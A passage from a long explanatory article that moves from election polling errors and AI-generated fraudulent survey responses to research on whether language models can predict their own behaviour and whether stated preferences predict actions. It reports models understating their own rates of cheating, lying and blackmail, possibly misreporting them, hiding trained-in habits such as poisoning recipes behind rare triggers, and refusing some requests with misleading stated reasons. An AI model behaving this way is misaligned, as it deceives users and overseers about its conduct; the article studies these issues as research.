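| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose ten polls give a candidate 51 per cent on average in a two-candidate race. If we count only random error, the candidate's estimated chance of winning is 98 per cent. Including the error the polls share lowers the estimate to 69 per cent.

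An error shared across states can mislead forecasters even more. If a candidate has a 70 per cent chance in each of five states and the errors are unrelated, the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 400. If one error affects all five equally, the chance is 3 in 10. On the day before the 2016 election, the New York Times gave Hillary Clinton an 85 per cent chance of winning. Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but he did so in many states and won nearly all the important ones.

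### Seventy years of polls in 45 countries

Claims that polls are getting worse became common after 2016. Jennings and Wlezien tested these claims in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, using more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They averaged the available polls and measured the error in each party's share.

In the final week before an election, the average polling error was 2.1 points in both the 1940s–50s and the 1960s–70s, and 2.0 points after 2000. In the eleven countries with regular polling since 1977, it fell by about 0.8 points over 40 years. But there was no significant trend in the error in the lead between the top two parties, so the evidence that polls have not become less accurate is stronger than the evidence that they have improved.

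Polls outside the United States also share errors. In the 16 countries for which Jennings and Wlezien knew the sample sizes, the average error was 1.8 points, compared with the 0.7 that random sampling would have produced. *A Moving Target?*, a study of 794 polls from Britain's 21 post-war general elections, found that much of the variation in polling error was between elections.

Polls for eleven prominent elections between 2015 and 2017, including the British and American ones that prompted official inquiries, had an average error of 2.6 points for the main parties. The earlier average for large parties was 2.3 points.

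### Three elections with Trump on the ballot

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reviewed the polls after each of the last three presidential elections. The most recent review, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), also recalculated the errors from earlier years. The table gives errors in the lead, in percentage points, for polls from the final two weeks. A plus sign means the polls overstated the Democrat's lead.

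| Election | National, average miss | National, direction | State, average miss | State, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 | 3.2 | −1.9 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 | 5.7 | +3.3 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 | 4.8 | +4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 | 3.0 | +2.6 |

AAPOR's review of 2016 polling found that the national polls had been about as accurate as usual, while errors in state polls reached historic highs. It attributed the errors to late decisions in Trump's favour and to state poll samples that had too many graduates and were not weighted by education. It found little evidence that Trump's supporters had lied to pollsters. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) also attributes a sizeable part of the error to the unusually large number of undecided voters.

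More pollsters then weighted by education, but the national polling error nearly doubled in 2020 and state polls became more biased towards the Democrat. The 2020 review ruled out late decisions, failure to weight by education and respondents hiding their support for Trump as the main causes. It did not establish the cause, but suggested that Trump's supporters may have been less willing to answer than other people, including other Republicans. Weighting by education cannot correct this, because the missing voters have the same education as the respondents counted in their place.

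Pollsters next tried weighting respondents by how they had voted in the previous election, as the USC poll had done in 2016. The 2024 task force tested this on raw data from several dozen polls. Before any weighting, the polls overstated the Democrats' margin by roughly 9 points on average. Weighting by demographics alone reduced the error to about 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4.

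This is fairly direct evidence that the correction helped, although some firms did equally well without it. The correction did not remove the error that the polls shared. In 2024 the national polls missed by an average of 2.6 points, 2.5 of them in the same direction, so nearly all the polls must have erred on the same side. Republicans in Republican-leaning counties remained harder to reach than Democrats there, and most polls overstated Democratic support among Hispanic voters.

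The polls also agreed with each other more closely than chance would predict. In swing states, their leads typically differed from the average by 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020. With simple random samples of 1,000 people, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about 3.2 points. Some observers suspected herding, in which pollsters adjust their figures to match other polls.

If a firm were copying other polls, its results would be closer to those published in the week before than to those published in the week after. The task force found this pattern at only one firm. This test could miss herding if every firm were doing it, because later polls would then copy earlier ones. But when the task force applied the same weights to the raw data, the results clustered about as tightly as the published polls had. Similar methods are therefore enough to explain the agreement, and they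 also make it weak evidence that the polls are right.

### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won the 2026 midterm elections by more than the polls had suggested. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that late polls of the national House vote put them about 9 points ahead, while the count was heading for a lead of about 14. Across the House vote and individual races, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average. The typical miss since 1998 was 2.8 points in either direction.

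Polls for the 2026 midterms got the overall direction right. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) notes that they pointed to a likely Democratic takeover of the House and enough winnable seats for a Senate majority. But the polling averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the races for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina, according to *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026).

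Accuracy varied widely between pollsters. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five firms' final polls in six Senate races rated as toss-ups, all of which Democrats won. The average error in the lead ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat's margin. Each firm polled only four to six of the races, so luck may explain much of the ranking.

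Chance cannot explain the national miss. Kellner (2026) points out in *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* that the miss appears in an average of more than 20 polls. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, random error in the average lead would typically be about 0.7 points.

Morris mainly blames likely-voter models, especially those that relied most on whether people had voted before. He weighted his own poll of all adults to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024, but those who said they would "definitely" vote in 2026 had favoured Kamala Harris by 5.2 points. A large survey of voters found a similar Harris lead, about 5 points, in the 2024 preferences of the actual 2026 electorate. In Morris's September and October polls, the "definitely" group preferred the Democrats by 15 points, close to the result.

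A rough calculation shows how much assuming the wrong electorate could matter. In the survey of voters, 97 per cent of Harris's 2024 voters backed Democrats for the House and 2 per cent backed Republicans. Among Trump's voters, the figures were 7 and 91 per cent. Democrats lead among the two groups combined by 10 points if they turn out in their 2026 proportions, but by only 4 if they turn out in their 2024 proportions. A pollster who knew exactly how both groups would vote, but assumed the 2024 electorate, would underestimate the Democratic lead by about 6 points.

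Kellner instead attributes about half the national miss to young voters and the rest to minorities. The main polls that published figures by age gave Democrats a lead of about 20 points among people under 30, but the New York Times's analysis of 25,000 voters put it at 41. The polls also understated the Democrats' lead among Black voters, putting it at 65 points rather than 80.

The two accounts overlap. If a likely-voter model drops young Democrats who have rarely voted, the remaining young people will look too Republican. Morris's evidence that the samples were sound comes mostly from a poll he helps to run, and he accepts that the poll would not show whether Trump voters who had switched sides were less likely to answer. The case for turnout as a major cause is good, but it does not rule out nonresponse as another.

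Past voting may still have been a good guide to individual turnout in 2026, as it was in Rogers and Aida's study. But a model based on past voting can identify most voters correctly and still get the balance between the parties wrong when one party's regular voters stay at home and the other's occasional voters turn out.

The reversal also shows the danger of assuming that the last election's average bias will recur. Neal Rothschild of Axios asks in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026) whether efforts to correct past misses contributed to the new one. Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, defend weighting by past vote and blame the turnout assumptions instead. Simply subtracting the 2.7 points by which polls of all offices had overstated Democrats in 2024 would have produced a forecast Democratic lead of about 6 points, and a miss of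 8 points instead of 5. Polls had shown almost no average lean in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, which was a warning against this correction.

### Answers written by AI

Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up online and receive small rewards. The rewards give people a reason to invent identities and answer as many surveys as possible, and AI makes this easier. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites an estimate that 15 to 30 per cent of market research responses are fraudulent. That figure covers every kind of fraud, including people who click through without reading.

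The best direct measurement of AI use is much lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Guntuku (2026) matched workers' ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions on a research platform. About 1 per cent of the submissions involved AI assistance, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Although 68 per cent of workers had used AI at least once, 5 per cent of workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

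The study covered workers on a high-quality platform who had agreed to share their histories. People running fake accounts would be unlikely to volunteer, so the result does not show how common automated fraud is on cheaper panels.

Fake respondents are hard to remove from opt-in polls. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested trap questions, an automated screening system and voter-file matching on a Pew Research Center opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024. None of these methods reliably solved the problem, and voter-file matching increased the error because it removed genuine people.

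The effect on an election poll depends on how the fake respondents answer. If they choose between two parties at random, they shrink the reported lead. A true lead of 14 points would appear as 13.9 if 1 per cent of responses were fake, and as 9.8 if 30 per cent were. Fraud at the top of NORC's range could produce most of the 2026 miss, but only if every poll used an opt-in panel and screened nobody out. Someone trying to mislead the public could distort a poll more, with fewer accounts, by having them all give the same answer.

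Surveys that select people at random from a list of the population are much less exposed to this problem, because nobody can volunteer for them. Pew Research Center says its own panel does not have it.

### How large an error of a few points is

Pollsters reply to their critics that they are trying to forecast behaviour, which is hard. Dimock (2026) argues in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that surveys capture people's preferences fairly well, but that people are bad at predicting whether they will vote. Polling errors are small compared with those of other intention surveys. A poll that gives a candidate 52 per cent instead of 50 overstates support by 4 per cent, while American households in 1987 overstated their computer purchases by more than 80 per cent.

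That comparison makes the polls look too good, because most people vote for the same party each time and a forecaster who ignored the polls could also come close. Armstrong and colleagues applied a harder test to sales surveys by comparing the forecast with an assumption of no change. The table applies the same test to the national lead, in percentage points, using the 2024 House vote as the starting point for 2026.

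| Election | Error of the average poll | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| President, 2016 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| President, 2020 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| President, 2024 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| House, 2026 | About 5 | About 17 |

The polls forecast three of the four elections better than the previous election's result did. The exception was 2020, when there was little change. As with sales surveys, the polls were most useful when the change was large.

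Elections are often close enough for a small error to reverse the prediction. Jennings and Wlezien note that errors tend to be largest for the biggest parties, the ones competing for power. After 2020, AAPOR warned that most polls "lack the precision necessary to predict the outcome of semi-close contests" (Good Morning America, *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*).

The reputation of a year's polls therefore depends heavily on whether they point to the right winner. In 2012 the national polls understated Barack Obama's lead by 3 points, three times the average error in Clinton's lead in 2016, but Obama won. The larger errors in 2016 were in the state polls, which failed to show that Trump would win.

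## Language models asked to predict their own behaviour

Developers can test a language model in only a small share of the situations it will meet in use, and long tasks that involve tools are especially expensive to test. They could instead ask the model how it would behave. Researchers can check its answer much as they check a shopper's buying plan, but they can also put the model in the same kind of situation hundreds of times, which they can't do with a household deciding whether to buy a car this year. They can therefore measure how often the model does something and compare that rate with the one it predicted.

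Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison for models from six companies. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each larger model twice, once without reasoning and once with a low level of reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. This gave twelve entries. The nine tests covered knowledge and several kinds of misbehaviour, including demographic bias in decisions about loans and jobs, cheating for points in an exam, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's booking rules, and blackmail in a simulated company.

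### Giving in to a mistaken user

In one test, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is right. For each subject, the researchers measure the share of initially correct answers that the model gives up. In a separate conversation, they describe this situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

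Each subject is one condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. The final scores come from 23 subjects that the researchers set aside while choosing the wording and other settings. The correlation measures discrimination, meaning whether the model can tell in which subjects it will give in more often. It doesn't show whether the predicted rates are too high or too low overall.

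A model that gives the same answer for every subject scores zero. Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model from Meta, did so by predicting that it would never give in. Its predictions of 0 per cent hid real differences between subjects, just as people who answered no when asked if they planned to buy differed in their chances of buying.

Even a perfect forecaster could not reach a correlation of 1, because chance affects the measured rates. Suppose a model answers 16 of the 20 questions in a subject correctly and has a 25 per cent chance of giving in on each. Its measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. If its true rates typically vary by 15 points between subjects, a forecaster who knew them all would get a correlation of only about 0.81. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They estimated it for each model on each test and left out pairs where it was below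 about 0.71, because chance then accounts for more than half of the variation. The ceiling serves the same purpose as the limit on R-squared in Juster's car survey.

### Asking about AI agents in general

The table shows the average correlation across models and tests, depending on what information the forecaster had and whose behaviour the question was about.

| Information | Forecast | Correlation |
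|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | An outside analyst, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
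| The exact test items | Other models about themselves, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Their average rate | +0.53 |

When the model was given only a description, its self-reports were almost worthless as predictions. Showing the model its own record or the exact items helped, but even with the items, its predictions typically reached about a quarter of the noise ceiling.

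Even when a model was shown the same items, it predicted its own behaviour no better when asked about itself than when asked about capable AI agents in general. The general question's 0.03 advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. The general question resembles asking people who will win an election, which has often forecast results at least as well as asking how they intend to vote.

The average of other models' answers predicted the target's behaviour better than the target's own answer did (+0.35 against +0.24), but averaging reduces random error, so this does not show that another model is a better judge of the target than the target itself. When Blandfort and Pawar compared single answers, a model's predictions correlated almost as strongly with the behaviour of other models (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27).

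The outside analyst was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the same record as the model it was assessing. It did better than the models did on their own records, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Sonnet 4 may simply have been better at reading records, so the researchers had six models read each other's records as well as their own. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's. A model therefore seems to have no advantage in interpreting its own past behaviour.

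The best forecast in the table was the average of other models' measured rates in the same conditions. This is an outside view, and it beat self-reports, just as past voting did in the turnout studies. But it is available only for conditions in which someone has already tested other models. The average of other models' self-reports, made from a description alone, scored only +0.10.

### Where models differ most

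A generic answer can be accurate if all models behave alike. On the knowledge test, models scored poorly on the same subjects, and their average scores predicted each model's results with a correlation of +0.83, which left almost nothing for self-knowledge to explain. On such a test, a model may know itself perfectly well even if its predictions about itself are no more accurate than a generic answer.

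To find the tests where self-knowledge could matter, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each model's behaviour the other models' average could not explain:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.4 and c is 0.8, the share is 75 per cent. The share was about 4 per cent for the knowledge test, 10 per cent for exam cheating and 97 per cent for breaking the airline's rules. These are upper limits on what self-knowledge could add, because a model may have stable habits that it cannot report.

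The result is therefore most informative for the tests with a high share. The airline test had the highest share, but it is a weak test because models saw only the opening of a long conversation and each score rests on seven conditions. On that test, a model's predictions about itself scored higher (+0.11) than its answers about AI agents in general (−0.09), but other models' answers about themselves scored higher still (+0.24).

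The test of demographic bias provides cleaner evidence because its model-specific share was high, at 76 per cent, it had 33 conditions, and the models had all the information that went into each decision. Self-predictions scored +0.26, the same as predictions about AI agents in general, and other models' answers scored +0.29. Asking a model about itself therefore did not reveal its model-specific behaviour.

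Across all the tests, self-predictions based on the exact items added a little to what the other models' behaviour already predicted, with a partial correlation of +0.12. Most of this improvement came from the tests of demographic bias and giving in to users. It could reflect some self-knowledge, but a careful reading of the items could also produce it.

### A bias in the model's favour

Naming the model changed the level of its predictions. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the test predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models saw the exact test items. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, naming the model raised the prediction.

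When models predicted their own behaviour from a description, their answers were 19 points too low on average. Their answers about AI agents in general were only 7 points too low, mostly because overestimates offset some of the underestimates. The typical error was about the same size, at 25 points for self-reports and 27 for the general question. For exam cheating, the general answers were 31 points too high, while self-reports were only 2 points too low. A tester who switches to the general question can therefore expect less average bias, but not more accurate individual forecasts.

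Models might be able to predict their behaviour but misreport it when asked directly. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which people report only how many items on a list apply to them. The difference in average count between lists with and without the sensitive item shows how common it is, without anyone having to admit to it. For the six smaller models on four tests, the correlation between the results and actual behaviour was 0.00.

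Some denials of bad behaviour became stronger when the description spelled out what the test measured. One Gemini model's average predicted rate of exam cheating fell from 75 per cent to zero once the description said that cheating meant picking a wrong answer for points. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that ignorance explains much of the models' failure to predict their own behaviour, but they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

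### Limits of the nine tests

All nine tests are public, so the models' training data may include them. That should make the models' behaviour easier to predict, which strengthens the negative result. It could also help models recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, which the study could not detect.

In nine of the 108 combinations of model and test, the model did not misbehave in any condition. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for example, never took the harmful action in the blackmail test and its companion scenarios. The researchers had to exclude these nine combinations because there was no variation in behaviour to predict. A model that answered "I would never do that" would have been correct in these cases, so the correlations leave out the models' most accurate denials.

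It is also uncertain whether larger models predict their own behaviour more accurately. On the four tests suitable for comparing them, the larger models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Across all twelve entries, models that scored higher on the knowledge test tended to give better self-reports, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The study used reasoning only at low effort, so it does not show how longer reasoning would affect the self-reports.

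### Predicting a single answer

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from much narrower questions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a given prompt. In one task, a model had to say what the second character of its output would be if asked to complete a sentence, without writing out the answer first.

Without further training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common result. The researchers therefore fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six sets of prompts that it had not seen in training. As a control, they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples contained everything there was to learn, both models should have predicted the first model's behaviour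 equally well.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did, so greater general ability cannot explain the result. More examples did not remove the difference, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that such an advantage can arise because two models differ in their training data or in how they learn. For instance, GPT-4o might learn to predict Llama's behaviour less easily than its own without any introspection by either model.

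Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed for long answers. Models could not beat the simple guess when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write or the tone of a film review. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o when both predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", a behaviour much like the one in Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

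Later studies that used the same kind of control reached different conclusions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. They ran this comparison only on two small models, and in the earlier study the weakest model, GPT-3.5, also had almost no advantage in predicting itself, so larger models might do better.

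Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's own explanations were slightly more useful for predicting its decisions than another model's explanations, in all five model families tested. Models made decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient. The explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 per cent of the prediction errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanation did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points than one from an unrelated model that had made the same decision.

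A model's explanation can also mislead forecasters. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all the forecasters to the wrong prediction.

### Describing a trained-in habit

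Other researchers change a model's behaviour on purpose and then ask it to describe itself. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. The models could then produce statements such as "The code I write is insecure". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) notes that nobody had trained them to describe themselves. This design guards against generic answers, because a model repeating what AI assistants are usually like would not produce that statement.

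In a related experiment, researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for the attributes of each option, and asked the models in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered to them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the stated and actual weights. When models without this training guessed the weights as a control, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models had learned something specific about themselves. But training might have stored a description of their preferences alongside the preferences themselves, in which case they could recall the description without observing how they made their choices.

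*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful after training made their behaviour harmful, and that their ratings moved back after further training corrected that behaviour. The shifts were weaker and less consistent in models trained on code.

Models are much worse at describing habits that appear only in rare circumstances. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied seven such habits, including replying in French after a rare marker in the prompt and adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and used one model with no hidden habit as a control.

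Researchers first measure how the model's internal activity on its own training data differs from its activity on ordinary prompts. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, to maintain that difference while the model answers general questions about itself, none of which mention the habit.

Each model answered 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a success if at least one of the five answers described the target behaviour. The new adapter's average success rate was 66 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier adapter trained on many other models. The new adapter described a wrong behaviour in 29 per cent of all answers, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier one. An auditor who did not already know the target behaviour would have to work out which descriptions were true.

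The adapter learns from the model's training data, so it might only be summarising that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied their method at five stages of training the French habit. At most 8 per cent of questions succeeded while the marker still had little effect on the model's replies, but more than half did once it had a strong effect. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports must have depended partly on what the model had learned.

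These results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's because naming a habit is a different task from forecasting how often a model will act on it. The adapter might reveal that a model gives dangerous advice, but not how often. It also did not reliably identify what triggers a habit, and many of its correct descriptions included an invented trigger. Most of these experiments also involved habits that researchers had recently trained into a model, which may be easier to detect than the ordinary tendencies Blandfort and Pawar measured.

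### Training changes the behaviour being predicted

If models don't know their own rates, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often they answered yes to different kinds of question. They then tested whether each model could predict its acquiescence gap, which measures its tendency to say yes. The gap is how much more often a model claims a behaviour when "yes" means claiming it than when "no" does. It varies widely between models, so a generic prediction is little help.

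All four models became better at predicting their own gap, but training also changed the gap. The average change was 4 to 5 percentage points for two models, 12 for Qwen2.5 and 27 for Llama 3.3. After training, Qwen's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). (The article's text gives Llama as the main example of this problem, but in its table Llama predicts its new behaviour better than its old.) The question-behaviour effect poses a similar problem in surveys.

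A tester therefore has to measure the model's behaviour again after training. Checking the new predictions against records from before training would make Qwen look better at predicting itself than it was.

Binder and colleagues found that a model's self-predictions can partly adjust when its behaviour changes. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in self-prediction. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

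However, learning to predict single answers does not seem to teach a model its general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models. Llama 3.3's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed a similar pattern. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model has to work out its next answer anyway and can learn to report something about it, but that while processing a single prompt it may not represent how often it behaves in some way across many situations. They have not tested this explanation, but they propose three tests that need only the models' answers and a more direct one that examines a model's internals.

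Training on rates improved some self-reports in the demographic bias test, but part of the gain did not come from self-knowledge. The correlation for Gemma 4's self-reports rose by 0.41, but the correlation between its behaviour and other models' average also rose, by 0.12, so Gemma had become more typical and easier for anyone to predict. When Llama was trained on single answers, becoming more typical accounted for essentially all of its improvement.

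## AI systems' stated choices compared with what they do in tasks

If a model predicts that it will give in to a mistaken user 20 times out of 100, a tester can check that forecast. Testers also ask models which of two things they prefer, which value matters more, or whether an action would be wrong. These answers contain no rate, so calibration does not apply to them. They are closer to the attitudes recorded in the early consumer surveys, such as whether people thought it was a good time to buy a car. They are still useful if they help someone predict what the model will do.

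### Preferences between recipients of donations

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated choices predict behaviour in tasks, using five models from two companies. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They first asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. They turned the choices into a ranking with Elo scores, a system devised for chess in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. When the models ranked 36 of the recipients directly, the order closely matched the Elo ranking, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92.

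In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked the models for help. Nothing in the prompts told them to act on their preferences.

| Behaviour | Link with the model's stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising which of two recipients to give to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing a hypothetical $100,000 between recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
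| Refusing to give this advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, slightly worse in one, no link in two |
| Completing longer tasks with tools to win money for a recipient | No significant link in any model |

The strongest result is the least surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The second prompt also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences. Models may favour the same causes, so a harder test would be whether a model's own ranking predicts its advice better than another model's ranking does.

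The refusals are further from the original question, but they affect users, who may not know that a model is more willing to discuss some recipients than others. The models' stated reasons for refusing did not reliably show this difference. When three of the models refused to advise on their favourite recipients, they said the choice was a personal one in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 51 to 61 per cent for their least favourite recipients. In the reading task, models sometimes said that answering would be cheating when the pattern of refusals suggested that they disliked the recipient.

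Preferences had very little effect on how well the models worked. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy on the reading questions ranged from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred.

An effect that small would have been undetectable in the longer tasks. Slama and colleagues compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite on 53 general tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts per task for each recipient. Each group of recipients therefore had 400 cybersecurity attempts, and with that many, chance would typically produce a gap of two or three percentage points in the success rate. The result rules out a large effect of preferences on success but not a small one.

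Success may also be the wrong measure. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in a task that earned a donation did depend on the recipient. A model can persist longer without succeeding more often, so the two findings are compatible.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences during tasks. The preferences may instead be shallow associations, consistent enough to produce a stable ranking but too weak to direct behaviour. The study could not distinguish between these explanations. It also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so it did not test whether a model would deliberately work less hard for a cause it disliked.

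Other studies have also found that models' stated preferences are consistent but only weakly affect their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between seven models' preferences and their behaviour, even though rankings fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94 per cent of further choices of the same kind. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated preferences to predict how they would play the final round of several games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would end up with. Researchers who test stated preferences only against other stated preferences will therefore be too confident about predicting behaviour.

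### Values in general and in particular cases

A general value might predict conduct poorly because it does not settle what to do when two values conflict. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas to test which values a model prioritises. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. If the model chooses to report the manipulation, truthfulness gains points and the values behind the other option lose them. The points from 3,000 dilemmas are used to rank 16 values for each model.

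The researchers also asked two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, directly which value in each pair was more important. The correlation between the rankings from these answers and those from the dilemmas was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures rule out a close match, but they do not show that the models choose the opposite of what they say, because with only 16 values, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.26 in either direction. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

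Chiu and colleagues then tested whether choices in dilemmas could predict risky behaviour. Actions that reflected truthfulness were 78 per cent less likely than others to involve seeking power, while those that reflected creativity were 2.9 times as likely to. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same language model labelled both the values and the risks of each action, and the two sets of labels overlap in meaning. An honest action, for example, is almost by definition not deceptive.

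HarmBench, a separate safety test, provides better evidence. It measures how well models resist requests for help with crimes and other harmful acts, none of which appear in the dilemmas. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), as did those that ranked truthfulness higher (0.43). Models that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation with safety, when chance would produce about one. But many of the models belong to the same families, so they are not 28 independent cases. Differences between models also don't show when any one of them will misbehave. Chiu and colleagues had direct answers about values from only two models, too few to test whether such answers would have predicted the HarmBench scores as well.

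Economists call preferences "revealed" when they are inferred from choices, which for people usually means real purchases. Chiu and colleagues use the same word for models' choices in the dilemmas. A model's choice between two written options is still only a statement of what it would do, although each dilemma is much more specific than a question about privacy in general.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared AI models' endorsement of 23 general principles with their choices in particular cases. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would hit one person, or two. They subtracted how often a model followed a principle in the cases from how often it endorsed that principle across ten wordings of the general question. A model that endorses a principle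 in nine of the ten wordings but follows it in half the cases scores 0.4.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.371 on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.355, where a higher score means less consistency. GPT-4.1 was most consistent on fairness (0.203) and least consistent on reciprocity, such as returning favours (0.617). It scored 1.0, the highest possible, on one question about risk.

A model can show some of these gaps without contradicting itself. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. The model then has to choose a partner as a man called Peter, and its choice for him can differ from its answer about people in general. Another question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The model then has to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", but a model that avoids the stereotype might favour neither word.

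### Letting a model decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gap comes from forcing models to choose. They used Chiu and colleagues' 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas with 24 models, but in some versions they let the models answer that the two options were equal or that it depended. They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Question about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
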